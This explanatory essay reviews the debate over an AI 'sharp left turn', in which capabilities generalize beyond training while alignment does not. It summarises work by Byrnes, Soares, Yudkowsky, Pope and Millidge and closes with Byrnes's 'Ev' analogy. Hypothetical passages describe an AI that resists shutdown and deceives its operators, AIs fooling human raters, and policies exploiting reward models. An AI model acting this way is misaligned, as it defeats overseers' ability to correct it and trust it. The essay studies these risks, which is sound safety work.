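# Steven Byrnes's review of the sharp-left-turn debate

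## The dispute: do an AI's abilities or its aims carry over better to new situations?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published the essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* in January 2025 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities begin to work in situations far from those it was trained in, but its good behaviour does not carry over as well. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect such a turn and think it would probably be catastrophic. Quintin Pope, Beren Millidge and others think the opposite, that good behaviour carries over better than abilities. Byrnes sets out both positions, replaces the analogy they had been arguing over with a new one, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

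In this debate, an AI's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its alignment is how well what it tries to do matches what its developers want it to do. Either one generalizes if it keeps working in situations unlike those the system met in training. Researchers call the change from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones a distribution shift. A self-driving car trained in Arizona undergoes a distribution shift in its first snowstorm. If it skids into a ditch, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it handles the snow perfectly but drives its passenger somewhere the passenger never wanted to go, its alignment has failed to generalize, and making the car more capable would not fix that.

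Byrnes came to AI safety from physics. He worked at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory in the Boston area, from 2015 to 2021. Since March 2021 he has worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human mental abilities. He is now a Research Fellow at Astera and is particularly interested in the brain's algorithms.

Byrnes filed the essay under the 2023 edition of LessWrong's annual review, in which users look back at older posts. The site groups such pieces under a tag, and Raemon, in *2023 Longform Reviews*, describes them as posts that review that year's essays "in a more holistic way". Byrnes's essay fits 2023 only loosely, since it responds to three pieces from 2022, two by Soares and one by Yudkowsky; an essay and a podcast interview by Pope and essays by Kaj Sotala and Jacob Cannell from 2023; and essays by Millidge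 and Katja Grace from 2024.

LessWrong's moderators "curated" the essay, meaning that they featured it on the site. They said that Byrnes had accurately represented the differing views on a contentious and confusing topic, and that his arguments were clear and easy to follow and check. They thought the essay both described the state of the argument and advanced it. They leaned slightly to one side themselves, since they also hoped readers would learn why the objections to simple evolutionary analogies "shouldn't make you very optimistic".

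### The case that abilities carry further

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made the pessimists' case in a 2022 post called *A central AI alignment problem*. He begins by predicting that a team will at some point build an AI whose skills extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. Nobody would need to train it specifically for its most impressive feats. Soares points out that humans reached the Moon even though natural selection had not selected them for skill at rocket engineering.

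Soares uses the image of an "attractor well", a hollow into which things roll from many starting points, to explain why such a system's skills would hold up in new situations while its alignment would not. In his account, learning to play a game, to run a simulated factory and to predict an experiment all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about adding up bags of apples. Many kinds of training therefore lead into the well, and natural selection reached it without foresight.

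However, a system can become good at reasoning whatever its goal is. Good thinking about chemistry helps a system that wants to cure a disease as much as one that wants to poison a reservoir. No comparably strong force pulls the goal towards what the developers prefer. Worse, becoming better at reasoning tends to break whatever good behaviour the developers had already trained in, because a system that reasons well about means and ends will notice that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches it off.

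Soares illustrates this with a fictional team, OpenMind, which trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds and finds that it readily pursues objectives described in English. The team trains it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, as practice for leaving the world mostly alone. The AI answers moral dilemmas correctly, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. OpenMind had also trained the AI out of a habit of convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the AI keeps the effect of that training but not of its training to accept shutdown. It now tries to avoid being switched off, and deceives its operators when deception is useful.

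The argument depends on a difference between those two lessons. Facing unpleasant facts helps a system pursue any goal, so further learning reinforces the habit. Accepting shutdown helps only if the system has the same goals as its operators; otherwise, the system would treat it as an error to correct.

Soares admits to summarizing the case that the turn will come at all more than arguing for it. The main support is the precedent of *Homo sapiens*, whose machines fly far faster and higher, and carry far more, than any other animal can. Soares also discounts in advance the evidence that critics find most reassuring, which is that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. On this view, that tells us little about what a model would do after the turn. Similarly, chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but we shouldn't infer that a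 cleverer chimpanzee would be likelier than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger drive. Soares concedes that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so could AIs that pass certain thresholds of ability without any turn, but Soares does not name the thresholds. The argument may still be right, but observations of present systems can do little to confirm or refute it.

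In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's numbered list from 2022, Soares's colleague Yudkowsky gave a reason why an AI's abilities would carry over better than its aims. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and the errors show up in training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, then corrects both the belief and the faulty way of forming beliefs. Yudkowsky described this as reality "hitting back", and a wrong goal isn't corrected in the same way. An AI could behave well on every test its developers run but behave terribly in situations they never thought to test. Its predictions would all be correct, leaving no error for training to fix, and many different goals would be consistent with the same test results.

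Yudkowsky thinks developers' ratings of an AI's behaviour are too weak to supply the missing correction. Raters make systematic mistakes, which an AI that learns well will pick up, and an AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving the rater. He adds that greater intelligence is itself a distribution shift, because it gives an AI options that a less intelligent system didn't have. Problems may therefore first appear when an AI is capable enough for them to be dangerous.

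Both writers rely heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire because those drives led to surviving offspring in the environment they lived in. No ape could reason about genetic fitness, so it made no practical difference that no ape explicitly wanted it. Humans eventually became able to reason about it but still did not adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms, and they would fight any attempt to replace their enjoyment of food with a fitness calculation. Soares observes that clever people often want their beliefs to be more accurate, but do not similarly want to replace their appetites with the deliberate pursuit of fitness.

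Yudkowsky also argues that the link between human behaviour and fitness broke late and quickly. Farming arrived something like 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even then the link did not immediately break, so in his account an inspector visiting at that point would have reported that all was well. Contraception and much other new technology came later, in a quick burst, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together.

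Human evolution is a sample of one. Yudkowsky agrees, but thinks the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence deserves more weight than any number of cases where one didn't. Cannell and Grace doubt that humans have abandoned genetic fitness, and Pope doubts that natural selection resembles AI training closely enough for us to learn much about training from it.

### The case that judgement carries further

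Millidge's 2024 post, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, started from a passing remark in a technical paper on training language models with human feedback. In that kind of training, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the policy, the part that produces the answers, to earn high scores from the reward model. The remark was a conjecture that reward models usually generalize better than policies. Millidge reasoned that if this is true, alignment should generalize further than capabilities, the reverse of what the pessimists expect.

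Millidge offered five reasons for thinking so. One is that reward models work well although developers have never put serious effort into training them. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. The large model has already learned human values from its training text, because people write about their values constantly, and its ethical judgements are not obviously worse than a person's. Another reason is that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when building things. A judge who is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and will seldom go far wrong, while someone who is unsure how to build a thing must explore in just the right way to hit a narrow target.

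The remaining arguments are more general. In the theory of computation, checking a proof is often far easier than finding one, and Millidge takes this to reflect a broad feature of the world. Human life seems to show the same pattern. People mostly get into trouble because they do not know what they want or cannot get it, and rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. Small children know when things are not going as they wish, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it.

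Some of these grounds are stronger than others. The engineering evidence is the most direct because it concerns the systems in question. The comparison with proofs is weaker, since checking a proof requires only the proof, whereas judging a plan requires foreseeing what it will do. MIRI's list includes this objection: an AGI's outputs take effect through a vast and partly unknown world, and Yudkowsky denies that people could tell by inspection whether the consequences would be good. The remark about human troubles is also open to doubt because people disagree bitterly about whether a particular war or government was good, although Millidge could answer that each side judges correctly by its own standards.

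Millidge did not claim that alignment was solved. Someone must still decide which values to instil, and Millidge admitted to not fully understanding how to instil them in an agent that acts partly from trained habit and partly from explicit planning. The method can also fail if developers train a policy to maximize the reward model's score without constraint and the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. The policy can then find answers that score highly because of flaws in the reward model. Millidge noted that such an imbalance of power is typical of current systems. This caveat is important because a reward model that is accurate on ordinary cases can still fail when a capable AI optimizes for its score.

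Pope had put the optimists' case more vividly in June 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about research on AI risk. His example was using biology to bootstrap molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He argued that we can judge what such a machine should do well before we can build it. Neither he nor anyone else knew which twenty proteins should come first, and nor did GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the number of people the resulting nanofactory should disassemble was "clearly zero."

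Filan objected that some abilities carry over too. Scientists have learned general methods that help in many fields, and a person can become better at learning from data of any kind. Pope accepted the last point and expected AIs to surpass people at it. But Pope argued that a skilled learner still needs data, and that data from one field help only a little in another. For example, the people who developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not then work out nanotechnology from it. This made Pope hopeful about supervision, because if an AI needs experimental results to tell good designs from bad ones, its human overseers can examine the same results. This is reassuring only to the extent that the overseers can understand what they examine, and Pope claimed only that the AI's grounds would probably be "at least somewhat interpretable".

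### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they use different tests for whether alignment generalizes. For Pope and Millidge, it does if the AI, or its reward model, can still tell what people want in a situation that nobody foresaw. Soares and Yudkowsky also require that what people want still govern what the AI does there. An AI could meet the first standard but not the second. Pope's "zero", for example, is a judgement about an outcome, and the AI in Soares's OpenMind story could have given the same answer, since it did well on its moral dilemmas.

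"Capabilities" shifts its meaning in a similar way. When Pope says that capabilities generalize poorly, he means know-how in a particular field, such as which proteins to use. Soares means the general skill of acquiring know-how, which Filan kept bringing up. One can consistently believe that nobody can design a nanofactory today and that a good enough learner could work out how.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett tried to separate these meanings. He distinguished an AI that understands human values from one that will state them on request, and both from an AI that cares about them. An AI that understands right and wrong might still lie or keep silent, but one that reliably says which outcomes are good gives developers something they can build into other systems. Barnett thought that GPT-4 was on its way to doing this about as well as an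 ordinary person, and that MIRI's researchers, who had once described the task as hard, should become somewhat more optimistic. They replied, in Barnett's paraphrase, that the main difficulty had always been getting an AI to care. MIRI had already made this point in its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, with the example that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

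Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, so the reply does not refute his narrower point. A judge that developers can consult is useful, but it falls short of an aligned AI because, as Millidge himself cautions, a system trained merely to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit it.

Knowledge and motivation may still be connected. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Joe Carlsmith agrees that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But today's models learn such concepts very early, from enormous quantities of human writing, and Carlsmith thinks this makes their motives likelier to form around those concepts. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors the goal of inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. This difference weakens the evolutionary precedent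 where Soares and Yudkowsky most rely on it, although Carlsmith's claim is modest.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that the crux is the word "robustly". If an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, the optimists are right that the motive can guide it through a wide range of new situations, including many that its makers could not have handled themselves. The pessimists doubt that the motive will be robust. They suspect that one which looks sound today will not last as the AI's own discoveries keep changing its ideas and options.

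## Learning without a teacher: the loop that Byrnes puts at the centre

Over the last 100,000 years, humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains and no knowledge supplied from outside. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning, meaning that a system gets lastingly better just by running for longer. He uses "sharp left turn" more narrowly than Soares does, for the change from AI that lacks open-ended autonomous learning to AI that has it. Byrnes and Pope disagree about what made this learning possible in humans, and therefore about whether AI is likely to repeat it.

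### Why humans pulled ahead

Pope gave his explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won a first prize in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. An animal learns throughout its life, but it passes on only its genes, so what it has learned dies with it. Human culture let some of that learning survive.

Pope estimates how much difference this made by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, that comes to roughly 1.2 billion updates, while natural selection makes one. If people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The estimate treats one brain update as worth at least one step of natural selection. That is hard to check, but the gap is so wide that even large errors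 wouldn't close it.

On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly. The jump came because billions of times more optimization had gone into learning within lifetimes than into changing genes, and nearly all the results had been lost. Pope sees no similar untapped gain in AI training, because developers use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep what it produces. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it did for the final run. Researchers have tried systems in which an outer process trains an inner learner. One of these used 10 to 40 times more computing on the inner part, but later work got about the same performance with almost none of that extra computing.

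Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast in two ways. AIs could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do. They could also deliberately seek out new training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He considers the second route riskier because a system that keeps reshaping its own data could drift away from human values. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and he thinks researchers can study early versions of both in existing systems.

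The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the history in the LessWrong discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals also pass on what they learn, for example when the young copy their parents. If that were enough to set off rapid progress, many species would have built civilizations. Kulveit suggested other changes that might have been decisive. Ideas may have begun to spread like a virus that infects more than one new person per case, so that a small increase in copying made culture spread rapidly. Or people may have entered an arms race in understanding and manipulating one another. Kulveit concluded that we don't know why the human jump happened, which makes it hard to draw lessons for AI in either direction.

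Pope replied that the channels between animal generations are full, so each generation gets a fixed head start, whereas human culture can pass on more and more. This explains why other animals don't accumulate knowledge as humans do, but not why the human channel kept growing, which was Kulveit's question. A reader called yefreitor pointed out another gap: humans seem to have jumped twice, once when they began to behave like modern people and again after they took up farming, when culture was already passing knowledge on. These doubts matter because Pope's argument that evolution is irrelevant to AI depends on our understanding what caused the human jump and on AI development lacking that cause.

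### Generating, selecting and building

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes objects that Pope explains only part of how knowledge grows. Pope describes how people pass ideas on, notes that language models also take in ideas at a high rate, and infers that no similar jump lies ahead. Byrnes thinks passing ideas on isn't enough, and that progress needs a three-part loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that seem true or useful, and build further ideas on those without any fixed limit. Natural selection follows the same loop with genetic variations.

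An AI that can only generate ideas may still be very useful. It can keep up with human knowledge and even add to it if people do the selecting. Without them, it tends to produce more and more nonsense. Byrnes's example is misleading AI-generated pictures filling up search results. An AI with the whole loop could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know, much as we have gone beyond the ancient Egyptians.

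Byrnes's main illustration is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved the longer it trained. However, AlphaZero had a built-in simulator that could detect checkmate, so it always had accurate feedback on who had won. Developers can do something similar for mathematics with Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof is valid. An AI searches for proofs, Lean accepts or rejects them, and the AI learns from the results.

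But humans built modern mathematics without Lean. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to judge for oneself whether an idea is plausible and coherent. He compares it to an internal version of the error score that guides an AI's training. A mathematician may feel confused and dissatisfied for years, then recognize a better way of thinking when they find it. Byrnes's example is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside his colleagues but rebuilt large parts of mathematics, apparently because he had such a good sense of what was natural and elegant.

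Discernment matters because most fields have nothing like Lean. No program can certify a business plan, a military strategy or a theory in moral philosophy. Developers can train an AI on programming problems with automatic tests and hope it also improves at problems without them. Byrnes accepts that this worked to some extent for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model improved on new science and mathematics problems, though he had heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry.

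In Pope's account, a system can teach itself only if it has a "generator-discriminator gap", meaning that it is better at telling its good answers from its bad ones than at producing good answers. It can then produce many answers, score them and train on the best. In chess the gap is enormous, since anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Byrnes agrees, but adds that the system's judgement can improve too. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are promising, even if nobody gives them the right answers. If an AI's judgement could improve in the same way, its self-teaching need not stop at the limits of its initial judgement.

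### Is new data the bottleneck?

Byrnes divides selection into two kinds, testing ideas against new outside evidence and judging them by discernment. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, mathematicians without proof checkers use only discernment, and most human research uses both.

Pope puts much more weight on the evidence because he thinks, as he said on AXRP, that a skilled learner still needs data from each new field. If he is right, this need for data would limit how fast an AI could progress, and overseers could partly track its progress by counting its experiments.

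Byrnes calls this view "complete nonsense". In his metaphor, evidence is the fuel of research, while discernment is the engine and the steering wheel, because someone has to work out which measurement is worth making and what the result means. He points out that some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Sometimes they need no new measurements, because published papers already contain the data and nobody has analysed it properly. He says this happens constantly in his own neuroscience work.

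These examples show that better thinking can greatly reduce the amount of new data a discovery needs, but not that it can eliminate the need in a field like biology, where a plausible theory is often wrong. Byrnes's argument requires only the large reduction. If one researcher can learn from ten experiments what another learns from a thousand, then counting experiments is a poor way to estimate how much an AI knows.

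He also raises a cynic's objection to his own view, that human discernment may contribute little. The fields without hard evidence, such as moral philosophy and economics, are the ones that seem to have made little progress in fifty years. Armies abandon old strategies only after disasters, and bad companies disappear only when they go bankrupt. One reader of the essay offered religion as a stronger example, since the best predictor of which religion people find convincing is the one they were born into.

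Byrnes replies that the cynic is partly right but overstates the point. He adds that in a community of researchers, those with good judgement also use evidence to defeat those with poor judgement. That would explain why bad philosophical ideas survive longer than bad scientific ones, even if some philosophers can tell the difference. He also says that the objection doesn't affect his larger argument, because an AI could run the loop on outside evidence alone. That is true, but an AI that had to rely on outside evidence in politics or strategy would need to try things out in the world, where people might notice its failures. The less useful discernment is in those fields, the more of Pope's speed limit remains.

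### How sudden would the change be?

Byrnes would bet that the sharp left turn will be fairly gradual, lasting perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. He thinks it could also happen overnight: a company might start a fresh training run with a better learning method, and the resulting AI might simply keep improving. He doesn't see the change as a single step that ends once AI starts to do science. Humans are still running the loop, and he is confident that another 100,000 years of it would transform our lives even more than the last 100,000 did.

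In the comments, a reader argued that progress would be slow enough for developers to learn from each generation of models. The reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing needed for a model's initial training grows as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Doubling the accuracy would therefore take about a million (2^20) times as much computing. If each new model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that keep one model well behaved will probably work on the next.

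Byrnes answered that this was a different kind of improvement, since people had made language models better over the previous six months by giving them more layers, more data and new training methods. He also excluded AIs doing AI research, which he compared to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without doing that. He said the change he had in mind had not yet begun, so observations of existing models could not settle what would happen to their aims after it.

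The reader replied that they mostly agreed, and that the scaling argument was aimed at other people's predictions of a sudden takeover. They still disagreed about warning, and would be surprised if a turn came without any after continuous progress. Byrnes's distinction weakens that expectation, because smooth improvement supplied by developers is little evidence of when models will start to improve without them. But if the change takes a couple of years, as he expects, it should be visible while it is happening.

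### What the AI proofs of 2026 change

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree, a claim that anyone could check. He didn't deny that they had discernment, since a chatbot could already give a decent opinion on whether an idea was plausible. But their selections didn't accumulate. A person who spots a mistake stops believing it, and a healthy scientific field removes it from the textbooks. A language model could correct itself only within its context window, the limited text it can take into account at once. The correction didn't change its weights, the internal numbers that hold most of its knowledge, unless developers trained it again.

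He also remarked that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture, and joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. That remark is now out of date, because OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 and said that the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, but gave no count of failed attempts. One of the ten concerns the multicolour Ramsey number. If every line between a set of points is given one of *k* colours, and there are enough points, some triangle must have three sides of the same colour. The AI proved that the number of points required grows faster than exponentially in *k*. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not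 necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that by late November AI systems had also helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

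How the AIs judged their ideas along the way matters to Byrnes's argument. If Lean had accepted or rejected each attempt, the proofs would resemble AlphaZero's chess and be little evidence of discernment. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to have been found differently. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the process as a closed loop of construction, correction and verification. The agents may have used other checks during the search, but this order of events suggests that Lean mainly confirmed an argument they had already found. If so, they must have had some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones. In January 2025 Byrnes had said that open-ended mathematics without a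 proof checker was definitely beyond the AIs of the day.

The result is less clear-cut because, as VentureBeat observes, researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) finds that AI can do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that overall productivity has risen only about 50%. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems worth proving and reorganize the results until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of this work. Gowers argued in August that if AI were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, its speed would produce a flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released 372 papers together, which looks much more like the flood he described.

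### Do the systems keep what they learn?

Finding a proof doesn't necessarily make a system permanently better at mathematics, and this is now the strongest part of Byrnes's case. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he conceded that if pressed for a prediction he would have underestimated language models. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", because they might keep improving in some ways while never matching the human brain in others. In a thought experiment, he imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and the world economy. Byrnes doesn't think the models would keep building new knowledge on new knowledge, because all of it would have to fit in their context windows.

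He explains why in the comments on another 2026 essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, and then given linear algebra textbooks to read, could not extend the subject. A model passes its text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and he thinks there are too many such steps for the layers available. He doesn't think notes solve the problem, because the model reads them with the same unchanged weights and so understands them no better than the textbook. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, and the textbook gradually starts to make sense.

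One reader replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Each explanation would put a new idea in a form that the early layers could absorb quickly, so that the later layers could build on it. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought that further training might teach them to do it. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require new branches of mathematics. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so both predictions rest on reasoning about how the models work.

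Byrnes also cited mathematicians' general agreement that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. That evidence has weakened. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 of OpenAI's October papers, one of which gives a very slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. He expects that mathematicians who understood those ideas could do all sorts of new things with them, but notes that people could instead leave the understanding and applying, the last part of Byrnes's loop, to AI models as well.

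Researchers disagree about how close this is. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, online by June 2026, says that no frontier model can yet learn by changing its own weights as it works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel see this as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it is easier than it looks. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that models are getting better at using notes and memory files, and that these should become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 even if the weights never change.

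If notes are enough, the change Byrnes describes may already have started, and in the gradual form he thought more likely. The 88-hour search resembles his locked building in some ways, since the agents ended up with mathematics nobody had given them. A system would provide evidence of the full loop if it solved its hundredth problem more easily because of the previous ninety-nine, without its developers retraining it in between.

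## The story of Ev: a replacement for the evolution analogy

Byrnes expects AI to go through a change like the human one, but he does not rely on the evolutionary precedent as Soares and Yudkowsky do. He agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he allows that evolution can illustrate a claim about learning processes in general, or show that something is possible. But learning processes are too broad a category to tell us how one particular kind of AI will behave. He therefore tells a version of the human story in which an engineer takes the place of natural selection.

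### The genome as source code

Byrnes had already argued for this replacement in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In the usual analogy, natural selection stands for the training process and the brain for the trained AI. This assumes that an automated search designs nearly all of the AI's inner workings, and that its programmers don't understand the result. It also assumes that the finished AI can think without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

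Byrnes doubts that anyone will build AGI in a way that fits all of this. An automated search has to run its candidate programs millions of times, so it suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on a few simple principles. Byrnes points out that people wrote all the familiar ones themselves and used automated search only to adjust some of the settings.

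Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that programmers write. The table combines this comparison with the later story, in which a fictional designer called Ev replaces natural selection.

| In the human case | In the AI case |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| An adult | The trained system, which may go on learning |
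| Ev, who designs the genome | The programmers |
| 100,000 years of civilization in Ev's absence | AIs working things out for themselves, without people understanding and approving each step |

Pope also objects to the usual analogy because each brain learns throughout its own life, from rewards and from its own mistaken predictions. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are therefore separate training runs of much the same system on different data. People tell the story of contraception as though evolution had trained humans in ancient Africa and then deployed them in the modern world, where they misbehaved, but nobody alive today learned anything in ancient Africa. The forager and the office worker want different things because they learned from different data, and this doesn't tell us whether a single trained AI would behave differently in a new environment.

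The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little comfort in this. If Pope is right, the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on its training data and conditions, which developers keep changing.

Pope's objection also applies to Byrnes's story, since the people Ev finds in 2025 are not the ones she tested. But the story requires only that the built-in design stay the same while the learners change what there is to learn from. An AI that kept learning from its own discoveries would meet that condition, but one whose weights stayed fixed after training would fit the story less well.

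### What Ev built and what she found

In Byrnes's story, Ev is an intelligent but not all-knowing demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. Sotala pointed out that fitness is relative, so the average across the species cannot rise. Byrnes therefore specifies that Ev wants each person's fitness to be about as high as small changes could make it, with everyone else held fixed.

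Ev gives the brain a powerful learning algorithm so that people can understand the world and act well in it. The algorithm needs something to aim for, so she adds innate drives, the built-in rewards and penalties that steer learning. These play the same role as the reward function in an AI. Ev wants people to avoid injury, for example, so she makes injuries painful. She then tries out groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves until 2025.

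The drive for sweetness shows what can go wrong. Ev wants people to eat sugary food, so she puts a detector on the tongue and has the brain deliver a reward when the detector fires, with a larger reward if the person is hungry. In the test environment, sweet food is mostly things like ripe fruit. People learn where the fruit grows and when it ripens, and eating it makes them better nourished, even if they know nothing about genetic fitness.

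Over the following millennia, people learn to refine sugar and freeze cream. Ice cream sets off the detector more strongly than fruit does, and people can have it whenever they like. The detector and the reward still work, and people have become much better at getting what they want, but sweetness is no longer a reliable sign that food is good for them. Ev chose the drive based on the foods that existed at the time, and the people she created then invented new ones. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Ev had seen animals behave oddly after the climate changed or a new species arrived, and occasionally after they altered their own habitat, such as by digging holes that changed the soil. She had never seen a species change its own circumstances so quickly or so drastically.

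Some of the other surprises don't involve new technology. People care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky, or about exactly which tattoos they have, and Ev could not have predicted such things in detail. People also alter the drives she gave them, taking Ozempic if they dislike their hunger or Adderall if they dislike how their attention works. Ev had some warning of this from the few drugs and methods of contraception in her test environment, but she would not have foreseen how far it would go.

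Byrnes also says that cultures seem to drift towards reward hacking as their technology improves. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all act on innate drives more directly than what came before. He doesn't claim that individuals simply want as much reward as possible. He doesn't want to take cocaine, for example, although it would be rewarding.

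The drives behind friendship and morality have so far been harder to exploit, because other people are still the main way to satisfy them. Byrnes worries that artificial companions will change this. Character.ai claimed to be serving 20,000 queries a second, and he expects later products to add expressive faces and voices. An AGI with human-like social instincts might find similar substitutes for contact with real people.

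One reader doubted that video games belong on the list. Many popular games exercise useful mental abilities, and in the best-selling one, *Minecraft*, players build things. If Ev gave people curiosity to make them explore and learn, some games may serve that purpose. The drift is less uniform than Byrnes's list suggests, though this doesn't affect the ice cream example.

### How much of evolution's strangeness the story keeps

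Pope argues that a developer could repeat the human case, for the same reasons, only by doing three strange things. First, the developer would have to create a learner inside the training process and give it an objective that omits what the developer wants, just as the brain's rewards omit genetic fitness. Second, the developer would have to give this inner learner billions of times more optimization than the process around it. Third, the developer would have to let it run unsupervised, just as natural selection doesn't intervene when a person learns habits that are bad for fitness. Pope compares this to a car company, run by insane space clowns, that fits landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from its cars exploding.

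Mowshowitz thought the danger didn't require conditions this strict. In his view, an inner learner could arise without anyone intending it. It would need to be better than the outer process at the tasks that matter, but not billions of times stronger. He also thought ineffective supervision could be as bad as none.

Byrnes explains the jump in human abilities by the three-part loop, so Ev's story doesn't require the billionfold difference that Pope uses to explain it. Ev writes a learning algorithm and runs it, as AI programmers do, so the story also doesn't require one learner hidden inside another.

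The story depends on Ev having failed to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake. If they had wanted it, they would have judged each new food by its effect on their descendants, and ice cream would have been much less of a problem. Leaving out the real goal is less bizarre in AI than Pope's landmines suggest, because a developer who rewards an imperfect substitute for that goal does the same thing. The story also depends on Ev being away, since she could have corrected the taste for sugar if she had visited every few years. Whether people could supervise an AI that closely is a separate dispute.

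### Should Ev be pleased?

In Africa, Ev got people to behave in ways that served genetic fitness without making them want genetic fitness itself, and people still don't want it. Byrnes remarks that if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. He thinks the absence of this desire mattered more as people became better able to reshape their surroundings.

Soares had pointed out that people would not trade their enjoyment of food for a fitness calculation. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he proposes a harsher test, in which someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would gladly accept, but most people would refuse.

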